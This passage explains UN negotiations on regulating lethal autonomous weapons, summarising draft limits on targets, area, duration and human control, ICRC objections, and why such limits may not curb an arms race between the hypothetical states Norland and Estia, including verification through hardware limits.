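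On 21 November the members settled for a two-year process to "elaborate" an agreement. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the agreement should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

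An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained several limits on how armies use these weapons:

- **Targets:** states should limit the types of target and use the weapons only against military objects.
- **Area:** the weapons should operate only within a defined perimeter.
- **Duration and number:** states should limit how long a weapon operates on its own and how many attacks it makes.
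- **Human control:** people should be able to deactivate a weapon in time, and it should not significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

The limits on targets became weaker during the negotiations. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the draft of July 2026 no longer restricted the weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus, by contrast, can be a legitimate target in the morning when it is carrying soldiers and be full of civilians by the afternoon. The ICRC wanted to restore the restriction and ban autonomous weapons that target people.

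These proposals aim mainly to protect civilians, and they would not necessarily make an arms race less likely. A drone that attacks only tanks and radars is still very useful to an invader. Limits on what each weapon can do also don't limit how many weapons a country has. If every Norlandic drone may make only one attack per flight, a fleet of 1,000 can still make 1,000 attacks at once. To reduce T much, Norland and Estia would also need to cap the number of drones, as the European treaty did for tanks.

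The December 2025 draft provided for states to review their own weapons but not for outside inspections. Most of its limits could be set in software, but limits built into the hardware would be easier to check. If Estia's drones had batteries that lasted 20 minutes, an inspector could measure their range without reading their code. Norland would still have to watch for a stock of larger batteries.
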